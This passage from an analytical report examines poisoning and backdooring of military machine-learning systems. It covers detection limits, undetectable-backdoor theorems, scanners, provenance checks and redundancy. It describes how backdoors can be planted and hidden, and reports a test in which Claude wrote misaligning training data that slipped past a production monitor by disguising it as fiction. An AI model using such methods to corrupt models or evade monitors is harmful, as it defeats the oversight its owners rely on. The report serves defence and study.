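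But an unreliable weapon can still be worth using if it is cheap. If saving a launcher is worth $10 million to its owner, a 0.9 per cent chance of saving one is worth $90,000. Doctoring a collection of photographs might well cost less than that.

### Whether anyone has completed the chain

No public case appears to show a deliberately altered input changing what an armed force did with a machine-learning system in war. In the cases of the false warships and the tyres on Russian bombers, somebody altered or may have altered the input, but there is no public evidence that this changed a military decision.

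In a Chinese exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds in the Gobi Desert, the commander of the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. This fooled the Blue side's sensors and its AI-assisted targeting. Blue fired at what looked like Red's artillery and gave away its own positions in doing so. As Blue began to move its guns, the organisers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

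In this exercise, false objects changed what a force did, and the force suffered badly as a result. However, Defense One's account doesn't separate the software's mistakes from the officers', and decoys have fooled officers for centuries without any software. Nobody had altered the training data, so the exercise doesn't show whether the effects of poisoned data would have survived later training.

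A much older case comes from the Vietnam War, when the US Air Force used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos, hoping to find and attack North Vietnamese supply lines. The enemy on the ground easily spoofed the system, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The system didn't use machine learning, but the case shows that an army can interfere with an expensive automated system without breaking into it.

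The lack of a known modern case is only weak evidence that such attacks fail. An air force that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret, and so would the attacker. There is certainly interest in trying. In a 2024 study, Chinese military researchers listed data pollution and inserting backdoors among their methods, and *PLA Daily* has described data, algorithms and computing power as three targets to hit at once.

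### Corrupting data as a military strategy

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis of large datasets makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect how civilians use data. They note that many armed forces now use decision-support systems. The United States used Maven for targeting decisions in Iran, while Russia, China and Israel are adopting systems for tasks ranging from logistics to cyber operations. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

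Armed forces have always tried to deceive each other, but analysts used to ignore most of the world's data because they had no time to read it. An army that expects enemy software to process everything has a reason to corrupt whatever data it can reach, even if it can't predict which false record will matter. Much of that data is civilian. If a navy broadcast false ship positions to confuse an enemy's targeting software, nearby merchant crews would receive them too and might change course to avoid ships that didn't exist.

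Civilians may be more exposed than the intended victim. Suppose the doctored photographs lower a model's general accuracy, so that the attack needs no trigger. Under the remaining invented probabilities, the attack would have a 3 per cent chance of succeeding against the air force, but a 12 per cent chance of harming a disaster-relief agency that used the same photographs without a filter or a second team of reviewers. An attack that fails against the air force could still cause the agency to overlook a flooded village.

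The chain is also a reason to doubt that data corruption will become a major strategy, since armies might try it and find that too few attempts produce any visible result. But civilians could suffer from the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.

### Damage to the attacker's own systems

Poisoning a source that both sides use can backfire. Russia uses American-built AI for attack drones, cyberattacks and fake news, as Tucker reported in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones* (2026). If Russia poisoned the public text that American companies train their models on, it might weaken its own tools. The United States has a similar problem. Conti considers it particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets.

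A rough comparison shows when this should restrain an attacker. If p is the chance that the poison harms the enemy, G is what the attacker gains from that, q is the chance that it harms the attacker and L is the resulting loss, poisoning pays only when

p · G > q · L

If both sides use the same models in much the same way, p and q will be similar, and poisoning benefits the attacker only if the enemy would lose more. But an attacker that trains its own models can bring q close to zero, because it knows which items it altered and can remove them before training. A country that downloads finished models can't do this, so the restraint should be stronger for countries that depend on foreign models than for those that build their own.

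Even a country that builds its own models has companies, universities and allies that use public data. It could warn them which items to avoid, but the more people it warns, the more likely the enemy is to find out. It could also use a trigger that only the enemy's equipment would encounter. Conti also worries about retaliation with the same methods, which might discourage an attacker even if none of its own poisoned data came back to it.

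### Losing a system without a wrong answer

An owner may stop using a system merely because it suspects tampering. Suppose that a commander believes a report from the drone is wrong with probability p. A correct report brings a benefit B, and acting on a wrong one causes a loss L. Using the drone makes sense only if

(1 − p) · B > p · L, which means p < B/(B + L)

If a wrong report does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the drone is worth using only while the commander expects fewer than 1 per cent of its reports to be wrong. An opponent who raises the commander's estimate of the error rate from 0.5 to 2 per cent has put the drone out of use, even if every report it sends is correct. The commander might ground the drone after finding a few doctored photographs in the training data, or after the opponent falsely announces that it has poisoned the data.

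Conti treats lost confidence as an aim in itself. He expects an enemy that distrusts its targeting software to hesitate, make mistakes or go back to slower human methods. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic began as a dispute over contract terms, but it shows how suspicion can help get a system removed even when no wrong output has been reported. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement, despite officials' assurances.

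Doubt can also spread beyond one system. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Tucker quotes officials who say the information environment is "much less transparent" than it used to be and expect AI to make it worse. If officers start to doubt every source, they may ignore accurate warnings along with false ones.

Yet armed forces may not give up their software as readily as Conti hopes. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command responded to the failure in the Minab strike by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to check intelligence. Going back to human methods may also be impractical, because an army that now does with 20 people what once took 2,000 would have to find and train 1,980 more before it could switch the system off.

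## Why tampering is hard to detect and to attribute

Herpig's fourth premise is that owners can neither secure outside sources nor reliably recognise altered material. In the chain of invented probabilities, the air force's checks missed the doctored photographs half the time. A realistic figure depends on what the air force is trying to do. It might search a delivery of photographs for altered ones, search a finished model for hidden behaviour, or try to prove that neither its data nor its model has been tampered with. These are different tasks, though people often treat them as one. Other poisoned photographs may remain after an engineer deletes one, and a model may contain a backdoor that a scanner missed, so neither search can prove that there was no tampering.

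### Screening ten million photographs

Suppose that 250 photographs in a collection of 10 million are poisoned. The air force has a filter that catches 99 per cent of poisoned photographs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. On average, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 247.5 | 2.5 |
| Clean | 99,997.5 | 9,899,752.5 |

The chance that a flagged photograph is really poisoned is

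247.5 / (247.5 + 99,997.5) ≈ 0.25 per cent

or about one in 400. The filter is good, but clean photographs outnumber poisoned ones so heavily that its few mistakes swamp its successes. For half of the flagged photographs to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean photograph in 40,000.

If the air force only wants safer data, it can delete everything the filter flags. It would lose 1 per cent of its photographs and keep two or three poisoned ones, far fewer than the 100 documents that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who wanted 250 to get through would have to plant about 25,000. False alarms are a much bigger problem for anyone investigating whether an attack took place. One person would need about 1,670 hours to look at every flagged photograph for a minute each, and might still not recognise the poisoned ones.

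Deleting flagged photographs can also do harm if the false alarms aren't random. A filter that flags unusual photographs may remove the few that show launchers under snow. The air force would then have made its own drone worse at recognizing launchers in those conditions.

The 99 per cent is the most doubtful number in this calculation, because developers measure a filter on kinds of poison they already know. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude act as an attacker who could test its data on the monitor meant to catch it. Claude had to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would act against its developers' intentions, and the data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour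 in fiction and role-play.

The test deliberately favoured the attacker. An outsider would not normally be able to practise on Anthropic's monitor, and the company has other defences. But if an air force screens its data with a product that anyone can buy, its opponents can practise on their own copy. If practice reduced the catch rate from 99 to 20 per cent, 200 of the 250 poisoned photographs would get through, and the filter would still raise about 100,000 false alarms.

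A filter can miss harmful training data because the data contain nothing suspicious. Researchers on a fellowship programme run by Anthropic used a model that preferred owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too, though someone who read every number would see nothing wrong, as with the lists that taught a model to answer in German. Misalignment can also spread through data that look harmless. However, the effect occurs only if both models started from the same base model, so an attacker would have to know or guess which one the victim uses, which is easier if an army adapts a popular open-weight model than if it trains its own.

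### Why a good test score says little about a trigger

The air force could ignore the data and test the finished model instead but, as with the Pentagon's test prompts, it would find a backdoor only if a test picture contained the trigger. If a share t of ordinary pictures contains it, the chance that none of n test pictures does is

(1 − t)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one picture in a million, a test set of 10,000 pictures has a 99 per cent chance of containing no pictures with the trigger. If one did get into the test, the resulting error would lower the score by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the engineers would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

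If the drone classifies 10,000 test pictures without error, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.03 per cent for the same mix of pictures. But an attacker can change that mix by painting the marking on every launcher, and the drone might then miss nearly all the launchers.

Testing every possible trigger would take too long. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and a computer that tested a million per second would need more than three million years to test them all. Practical scanners therefore use the model's parameters or behaviour to guide the search.

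### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no such guidance can help. They consider a customer, such as a bank, who pays a company to train a classifier. The company returns a classifier h̃ and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can change any input x slightly into an input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

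h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

A company that trains a loan-approval classifier for a bank could plant a backdoor in it, then sell applicants advice on altering the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank always says yes. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

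Their most general result concerns a customer who can only send inputs to the classifier and read its answers. It uses digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and checked with a public one. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's normal answer. Nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature without the secret key, so the customer's tests never set off the backdoor.

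This method works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. A customer who examined the model's internals might notice the checker, but still couldn't find an input that activates it.

A stronger result covers a customer who can see everything, including the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network called random Fourier features:

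h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random, and the company draws them once at the start. An honest company draws the entries of each gᵢ from a bell curve. A dishonest one uses a slightly different distribution, in which the product of gᵢ with a secret vector k is always close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn, and

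cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu)

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too.

To detect this backdoor, the customer would have to distinguish the altered random vectors from genuine ones. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a proof that an efficient way to do this would also give an efficient way to find a very short step between two points of any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve this problem efficiently.

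The dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only in its choice of random numbers. A proof that it used the right program and data would therefore protect the bank only if the proof also covered the random numbers.

### Which attackers the theorem covers

The result about fully visible models applies only to small networks of this kind and to one similar type. Developers of modern image and language models adjust every layer in training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that. They did show that any network can be rewritten so that further training by the usual method changes nothing, which would preserve a signature checker. But a customer who saw that retraining had no effect would presumably become suspicious.

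The attacker also has to add the secret vector quite exactly. In a small example, its product with a random vector might be 6.5. If the attacker adds a vector that is 10 per cent too long, the product becomes 7.15, which is nearly a whole number, and that cosine hardly changes. An attacker can be this precise when typing a number into a loan application, but not when painting a launcher that a camera will later film. The theorem is therefore more worrying for systems that take in digital records than for the drone.

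*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Old Dominion University and a laboratory of the US National Security Agency built the backdoor with ordinary scientific software. The backdoored classifier was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean one. The real key reversed 87 per cent of its answers, and more than 99 per cent after the team adjusted one setting. A random false key reversed about half, as chance would predict. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored and clean models.

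But these were standard tests, and a cleverer one might do better. Collins and colleagues used inputs of at most 128 numbers and didn't establish that the hidden pattern is hard to find at that size. Their work shows that building such a backdoor requires no special cryptographic tools, but the claim that nobody can detect it depends on the theorem and its assumption.

Most importantly for Herpig's argument, the theorem is about a dishonest trainer, and someone who sells photographs to the air force doesn't choose the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't create this kind of secrecy. The backdoor works only if the model learns from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training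 and learn the same rule, and if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the backdoor won't work either.

Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The trigger was a secret property of a list of 16 numbers. When the property depended on only one of the numbers, the backdoored models correctly identified whether a list had it 86 to 94 per cent of the time, and the defender's models did so 85 to 93 per cent of the time. When the property depended on all 16 numbers in a complicated way, both sets of models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

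This helps defenders, but they first need examples of triggers, and an air force with labelled triggers already knows that something is wrong. Kaneko tried to get examples from the backdoored model itself with an existing search tool. This worked for triggers made of up to eight phrases that had to appear together, but mostly failed with ten. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves, as in some clean-label attacks.

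### The lattice results of 2026

Mathematicians and AI systems made surprising progress against lattice cryptography in 2026, so the theorem's assumption needs checking. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found a much faster quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes cryptography more efficient but can also help an attacker. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and some of its other results strengthened the case for relying on unstructured lattices.

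The theorem depends on problems being hard for arbitrary lattices, so this attack doesn't affect it. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, several of which use structured lattices. An efficient method for all lattices would work on structured ones too, so the announcement suggests that neither company has found one.

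The version of the theorem for the other type of network depends on the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no efficient algorithm can find a fairly small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reported in September that nobody had found such an algorithm despite decades of effort. The signature method is even safer for the attacker, who can switch to another signature scheme if one is broken.

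Both parts of the theorem therefore still stood in early December 2026. If someone refuted the lattice assumption, the air force could detect one unusual kind of backdoor, but it would still have no scanner for the models it uses.

### What backdoor scanners can find

Most real attackers would probably plant cruder backdoors than those of Goldwasser and colleagues. The largest effort to detect these cruder backdoors was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Testers trained collections of clean and backdoored models, and competing teams submitted detectors to run on models the teams hadn't seen.

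Two methods worked best for detecting backdoors, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models, particularly when the defender has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that causes it. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

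In one test with language models, the best detectors from four teams scored perfectly, but every backdoor in that test worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied, and in the worst case a detector that had scored perfectly did about as well as guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference to most detectors.

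The poor result matters because an attacker may be content with a weak backdoor. If a marking hides a launcher 30 per cent of the time, an army with ten marked launchers can expect to hide three. A weak backdoor also needs less poisoned data, which makes the tampering harder to find.

An engineer who finds a trigger might know that the model was compromised but still be unable to tell air force analysts what to look for on the ground. In a 2024 competition, researchers from the programme tried to turn the blurry patterns that trigger inversion produces into recognisable pictures. They showed the results to 100 people, who chose from eight descriptions. When the trigger was a picture of a clownfish, 92 per cent chose correctly, but only 5 per cent did when it was a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing.

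Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that looks for backdoors in language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which of them behave like triggers. It needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model that stays on the supplier's computers. It works best if the trigger always leads to much the same output.

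Even if a scan finds a backdoor, the air force is left with a damaged model. The programme found that no method could remove a backdoor with certainty while preserving the model's normal performance. Its final report also describes traditional detection as obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation. That seems too sweeping given the perfect scores, although the teams that achieved them knew what sort of backdoor to expect, which an air force wouldn't know.

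### Guarantees and how much poison they tolerate

Some defences do come with a proof, though of something less than the absence of tampering. They guarantee that a limited amount of it can't change a particular answer. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed one in 2020. The owner divides the training data into many separate parts, trains a small model on each, and lets the models vote. One poisoned picture lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is safe as long as the number of poisoned pictures is less than

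(n₁ − n₂) / 2

If 700 of 1,000 models vote "launcher" and 200 vote "truck", up to 249 poisoned pictures can't change the result.

Each model is less accurate because it is trained on so little data, and the votes are usually closer on difficult pictures. With MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the answers against more than 500 added pictures. With 50,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they could guarantee half against only nine. An attacker who can sell an air force one doctored photograph can probably sell it ten, which is more than that guarantee covers.

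The guarantee would also disappear if all 1,000 models started from the same downloaded model, because a backdoor in that model could change every vote. An air force with few training images would probably need to start from a downloaded model.

Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that doesn't depend on how the model was trained. The owner adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the answers, so two inputs less than a distance σ apart must get almost the same result. This disables any trigger much smaller than σ. But an attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger, and a marking painted on a vehicle is already a large change. Raising σ enough to hide the marking could also hide the launcher.

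### Who had the advantage in 2020, and who has it now

In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) argued that some attacks on machine learning are harder to detect because they need little or no access to the victim's network. To show how easy an attack could be, Lohn altered a photograph of a Georgetown University building so that an image classifier, which had called it a castle with 86 per cent confidence, called it a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. Lohn also argued that retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new way to fool it, and judged that attackers appeared to have the edge "for the time being".

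Six years later, the judgement still holds for an attacker who can study a defence and practise against it, as Claude did with Anthropic's monitor and Nasr and colleagues did with defences against prompt injection. It is less convincing for war, because Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier and could edit the photograph directly. The report acknowledged that delivering an attack and causing the intended damage could be much harder, and that redundant components might prevent the damage. RAND's later trials with printed patches supported that caution.

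### Telling sabotage from a mistake

Suppose the air force discovers that its drone overlooks launchers with a white stripe. An opponent may have poisoned the training data. But the data may also have contained very few striped launchers, or a labeller may have marked several of them as trucks by mistake. The model would behave in much the same way in each case.

The TrojAI researchers found that models often develop "natural trojans", weaknesses that act like backdoors although nobody planted them. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An opponent can discover and exploit such a weakness without tampering with the data, so an enemy that starts painting white stripes on all its launchers hasn't necessarily done so.

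A calculation with invented numbers shows how much evidence an accusation needs. Suppose that 1 per cent of serious faults in military models come from sabotage. Half of all sabotaged models fail in a way that clearly helps one opponent, but so do 5 per cent of models with accidental faults. When the air force finds a fault that helps an opponent, the probability of sabotage is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9 per cent

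An accident is still a much better explanation than sabotage, even though the evidence is ten times as likely under sabotage. Stronger evidence of sabotage would be a group of mislabelled pictures that all came from one seller and showed the same odd symbol. A careful attacker would avoid such a pattern and might choose a trigger that looks like an ordinary gap in the data.

Wrongly suspecting sabotage also does harm, because the owner may drop an honest supplier or accuse a foreign government of something a labeller did by accident. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 could easily have led to such an accusation.

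### Evidence on other people's computers

When hackers break into an air force's network, investigators can examine login records, malicious programs and the addresses the intruders used. Someone who doctors a photograph before the air force buys it leaves no such evidence on the network. The air force's logs record an authorised engineer loading a file from an approved seller. Any useful traces are on the computers of the seller, the photographer or a labelling firm, possibly in another country. These businesses may have deleted the traces by the time the drone fails, and the air force may have no legal right to see them.

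Some public sources keep better records than private ones. Wikipedia stores every edit with its time and the account or internet address that made it. An investigator could find out exactly when a false sentence appeared, though not necessarily who was behind the account. Buying an expired domain also leaves a record with the company that sold it, though a buyer can try to hide their identity by giving a false name.

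Using a backdoor may leave more evidence than planting it. In the attack Collins and colleagues describe, the attacker adds the same secret vector to every input. If the owner keeps the model's inputs, an analyst might notice the repeated change, even though the model looks clean. But anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the vector and use the backdoor too, so the person who uses it isn't necessarily the one who planted it.

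By contrast, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that seeing other people's activated inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one with the signature method. A valid signature would therefore show that the sender had the secret key or got the signature from someone who did. It wouldn't identify the sender, but investigators who later found the key on a suspect's computer would have unusually strong proof.

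### Deterrence when nobody can name the attacker

A government that threatens to punish tampering has to notice it, recognise it as deliberate and identify the culprit. If a is the chance that it does all this and then responds, S is the damage its response would do and G is what the attacker hopes to gain, the threat deters only when

a · S > G

If *a* is 5 per cent, the attacker's loss from punishment would have to be more than 20 times what it hoped to gain. Threats on that scale are hard to believe, especially over altered photographs that may not have hurt anyone yet.

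Delay weakens the threat further. An opponent might poison a dataset years before the model trained on it fails in a war, and by then the people who ordered the poisoning may have left office. The victim also has a reason to keep quiet, because publishing its evidence would reveal to the attacker which checks had worked and to every other opponent that the drone had a weakness. Even publicized cases can go unsolved, as the case of the false warships has.

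An attacker's interests are harder to hide than its identity. A backdoor that protects launchers with one army's markings points to that army or its allies, though a third country could have chosen the markings to frame them. A more common trigger would reveal less, but it would also activate the backdoor by accident and make testers more likely to find it. Governments sometimes act on intelligence that would not convince a court, so weak public evidence may not protect an attacker.

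A government that cannot reliably attribute attacks can still discourage them by making them unlikely to succeed. This lowers G in the inequality rather than raising a or S, and it works equally well against an opponent, a criminal or a supplier that the government never identifies.

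## Protecting systems whose sources cannot be controlled

Even if the air force can't identify the people who doctor the photographs it buys, it can still try to make their work useless, most directly by no longer buying photographs.

### Bringing data and training inside the boundary

The air force could photograph vehicles with its own drones, employ its own labellers and train a model from scratch on its own servers. It would then not need the photo seller, the labelling firm or the publisher of the downloaded model. A bribed labeller would still be a danger, but the air force could vet its staff and check their work.

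Labelling 100,000 pictures at two minutes each takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work, which an air force can afford. Coverage is a bigger problem, because its drones can't fly freely over an opponent's bases in peacetime. Most of its pictures would show its own and its allies' vehicles, so the model might overlook the opponent's launchers even if nobody tampered with the data.

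Suppose a model trained partly on bought photographs misses 10 per cent of launchers, while one trained only on the air force's own pictures misses 15 per cent. With probability p, the bought photographs have planted a backdoor, and the enemy uses the trigger to hide every launcher. The expected share of launchers missed with the bought photographs is

(1 − p) · 0.10 + p · 1 = 0.10 + 0.90p

This exceeds 15 per cent only if p is above about 5.6 per cent. In the doctored photographs example, the invented probabilities for purchase, filtering and retraining multiply to 6 per cent, which would make the options almost equally good. But the average understates the danger of a backdoor, because the enemy can wait to use the trigger until it matters most.

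Training on a network with no internet connection protects the data and the model from intruders, but not from a bad file that an authorised engineer loads. *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces* (Paulus, 2025) describes how an outside file reached a well-guarded network in 2019–20. Russian spies targeted the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons by breaking into one of its software suppliers, SolarWinds, and sending the agency an update containing malware.

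The supply-chain guidance that Australia issued with seven other countries recommends quarantining outside data. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the edition New Zealand published in March 2026, advises owners to keep this data on separate, isolated machines and scan it before moving it to internal systems. This takes extra equipment and time, and works only as well as the scanner.

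A country could also build its own general-purpose models, which would give it control over the training and more reason to develop the skills needed to understand the models' risks. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* observes that licensing Maven from Palantir may be cheap for the US Army in the short term, but gives it less reason to develop such skills. For most countries, however, a national model would probably be weaker than the best commercial ones and would still depend on outside sources.

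In 2020, Herpig proposed a compromise in which governments and companies would pay for highly secure repositories of verified datasets, libraries and pre-trained models. Allies could share the cost, and small armies could use material they lack the staff to check themselves. Herpig acknowledged that such a repository would be a prime target and could become a single point of failure. An altered model that got past its checks could reach every army that relied on the repository.

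None of these measures covers what a deployed system observes, because a battlefield sensor is useful only if it takes in things its owner doesn't control. The air force can own every photograph, label and server, but it still can't control the paint on an enemy launcher. It can replace a commercial position feed with encrypted military signals. It can also cut its language models off from the open web, but then its analysts lose the useful news the web provided.

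### A valid signature on a poisoned file

Instead of producing everything itself, an owner can check where outside material came from. The basic tool is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one pixel of a photograph gives a completely different code. A seller who wants to protect a collection D computes its hash H(D) and signs the hash with a secret key k:

s = Sign(k, H(D))

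The air force downloads the collection, computes its hash and uses the seller's public key to check that s matches it. If someone altered the collection on the way, the check fails.

But suppose a photographer doctored 250 pictures before selling them to the photo company. The company doesn't notice and signs the whole collection. When the air force downloads it, the hash matches and the signature is valid, but this only shows that the air force received the same poisoned collection the company signed. NCSC-NZ likewise notes that a hash or signature verifies data against the source and doesn't cover changes made before publication. The malicious SolarWinds update, for example, carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature.

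Provenance therefore proves where data came from, but not that the data is harmless. Its usefulness depends on where the tampering happens. *AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance that the NSA wrote with the Australian directorate and other partners, recommends different measures for different kinds of public data.

| Source | Recommended measure | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of links to images, such as LAION | Store a hash with each link and discard any picture that doesn't match | Pictures that were bad when they joined the list |
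| Snapshots of Wikipedia | Randomise the order of articles, or freeze edits until reviewers have checked them | False or subtle edits that reviewers miss |
| Text and images crawled from the web | Trust an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many sites | Items from an attacker who controls enough sites |

The first measure would stop someone who buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures. It takes few resources but also discards good data, because a photograph's hash changes even if a website only resizes it. The measure for crawled data is worse for armed forces because it trusts only pictures that appear on many sites. Thousands of sites may show the same picture of a celebrity, while a clear photograph of a new missile launcher may appear on only one, so the rule would remove the rare pictures the air force needs most.

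NSA acknowledges that crawled pages have no original version that anyone could attach a hash to. It calls filtering them at scale a "best-effort endeavor", and advises organisations that can't check such data thoroughly to avoid using it for now. It also asks buyers to consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify formally that their products are free from *known* compromised data. An honest supplier could still sign that certificate for a dataset containing undiscovered poisoned data.

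One of the agency's recommendations is to add clean training data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. This advice looks doubtful because clean data didn't reliably weaken backdoors in later tests by Souly and colleagues or by Clarke and colleagues. It may still help against poison that only lowers a model's general accuracy.

### Lists of components

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Herpig recommended such lists for machine learning in 2020, and NCSC-NZ now advises owners to demand an AI version that includes a model's training data sources and known limitations. The drone's list would include the downloaded vision model, the purchased photographs and the code libraries.

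The list is useful once somebody discovers a problem, although it can't show that a component is safe. If another customer finds doctored pictures in the seller's collection, the air force can look up which of its models used that collection and withdraw them the same day. Without a list, engineers would have to reconstruct what their predecessors trained the models on years earlier. The NSA recommends a more detailed record, a signed log that staff can add to but nobody can alter unnoticed. The air force could use it to trace a doctored picture to the person who supplied it and remove everything else from the same source.

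Armies are far from having complete inventories even of their ordinary software. Paulus, of the German think tank SWP, found that the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, like many others, don't have a full overview of the software they use. Most suppliers don't provide a comprehensive list of components, and many existing lists are of poor quality. Paulus also advises against collecting all the inventories in a central register, because an intruder could steal it. An opponent who had the register would know which public datasets and models were worth poisoning.

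A customer can go further and rebuild the product. In a reproducible build, the supplier publishes the components and instructions, and the customer assembles them and checks that the result has the same hash. This works well for many programs. For a large language model, the customer would have to repeat the training at enormous cost, and training on modern chips often doesn't give identical results twice. The rebuilt model would also reproduce the effects of any poisoned data.

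### Sensors that fail separately

An owner who accepts that some bad inputs will get through can try to limit the harm. Herpig borrowed the phrase "assume breach" from information security for this approach, and recommended redundancy, checks on input data and evaluations by several parties.

Ukraine's experience shows the value of a second supplier. On the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Russian military intelligence hijacked the update system of Viasat, a satellite communications company, and used it to send customers' modems a program that disabled them. Ukraine's armed forces were the presumed target. The interference was indirect because it went through a supplier, although the modems ran ordinary software, not a machine-learning model. Paulus writes that the exact effect is unclear, partly because Starlink was also providing the Ukrainian military with satellite communications.

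An owner who uses several sensors also has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose the drone's camera misses 10 per cent of launchers, a radar misses 20 per cent, and each raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of empty sites. If their errors are independent, the combined rates of misses and false alarms depend heavily on the rule for combining the two sensors' reports.

| | Report a launcher if either sensor does | Report a launcher only if both do |
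|---|---|---|
| Launchers missed | 2% | 28% |
| False alarms at empty sites | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Launchers missed if a marking hides them from the camera | 20% | 100% |
| False alarms at decoys that fool the camera | 100% | 5% |

Reporting a target when either sensor detects it protects against hiding but lets through a decoy that fools one sensor. Requiring both sensors to detect the target protects against decoys but lets an opponent hide by defeating one sensor. An air force might reasonably use the first rule to decide where analysts should look and the second to decide where to fire. The second sensor also costs money, and a small drone may not be able to carry its weight or supply its power.

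Owners can apply the same idea to models by training several on different data and comparing their answers. Both sets of agency guidance recommend this. If one model has learned from poisoned photographs, it may disagree with the others often enough for engineers to investigate. NCSC-NZ warns that such ensembles are complex and may be impractical for lower-risk uses. Like the voting defence, ensembles protect poorly if all their models start from the same pre-trained model.

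### Permissions and fail-safes

Language models need different limits, because much of the damage from an injected instruction comes from what the model can do next. An assistant that reads web pages but can't send messages, delete files or open secret documents is much less useful to an attacker. Security engineers call this kind of restriction least privilege. It has become more urgent as armed forces adopt agents. In April, the NSA joined Australia and other partners in publishing guidance on adopting agents carefully (NSA, 2026).

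Narrow permissions make a system less useful to its owner too, as the official who complained about GenAI.mil found. They also don't help when the attacker only wants the assistant to leave a ship out of a summary, because the assistant can do that with just the permissions the analyst wants it to have.

A fail-safe puts a system into a harmless state when something looks wrong. For an autonomous weapon in an attack, this could mean holding fire and asking a person. A missile-defence system has no obvious harmless state, because doing nothing may let a missile through. An opponent can also trigger the fail-safe on purpose, for example by showing a drone strange patterns until it turns back. Herpig recommended having a person take part in or oversee the decision "whenever feasible", but warned that this may suggest human control where none exists.

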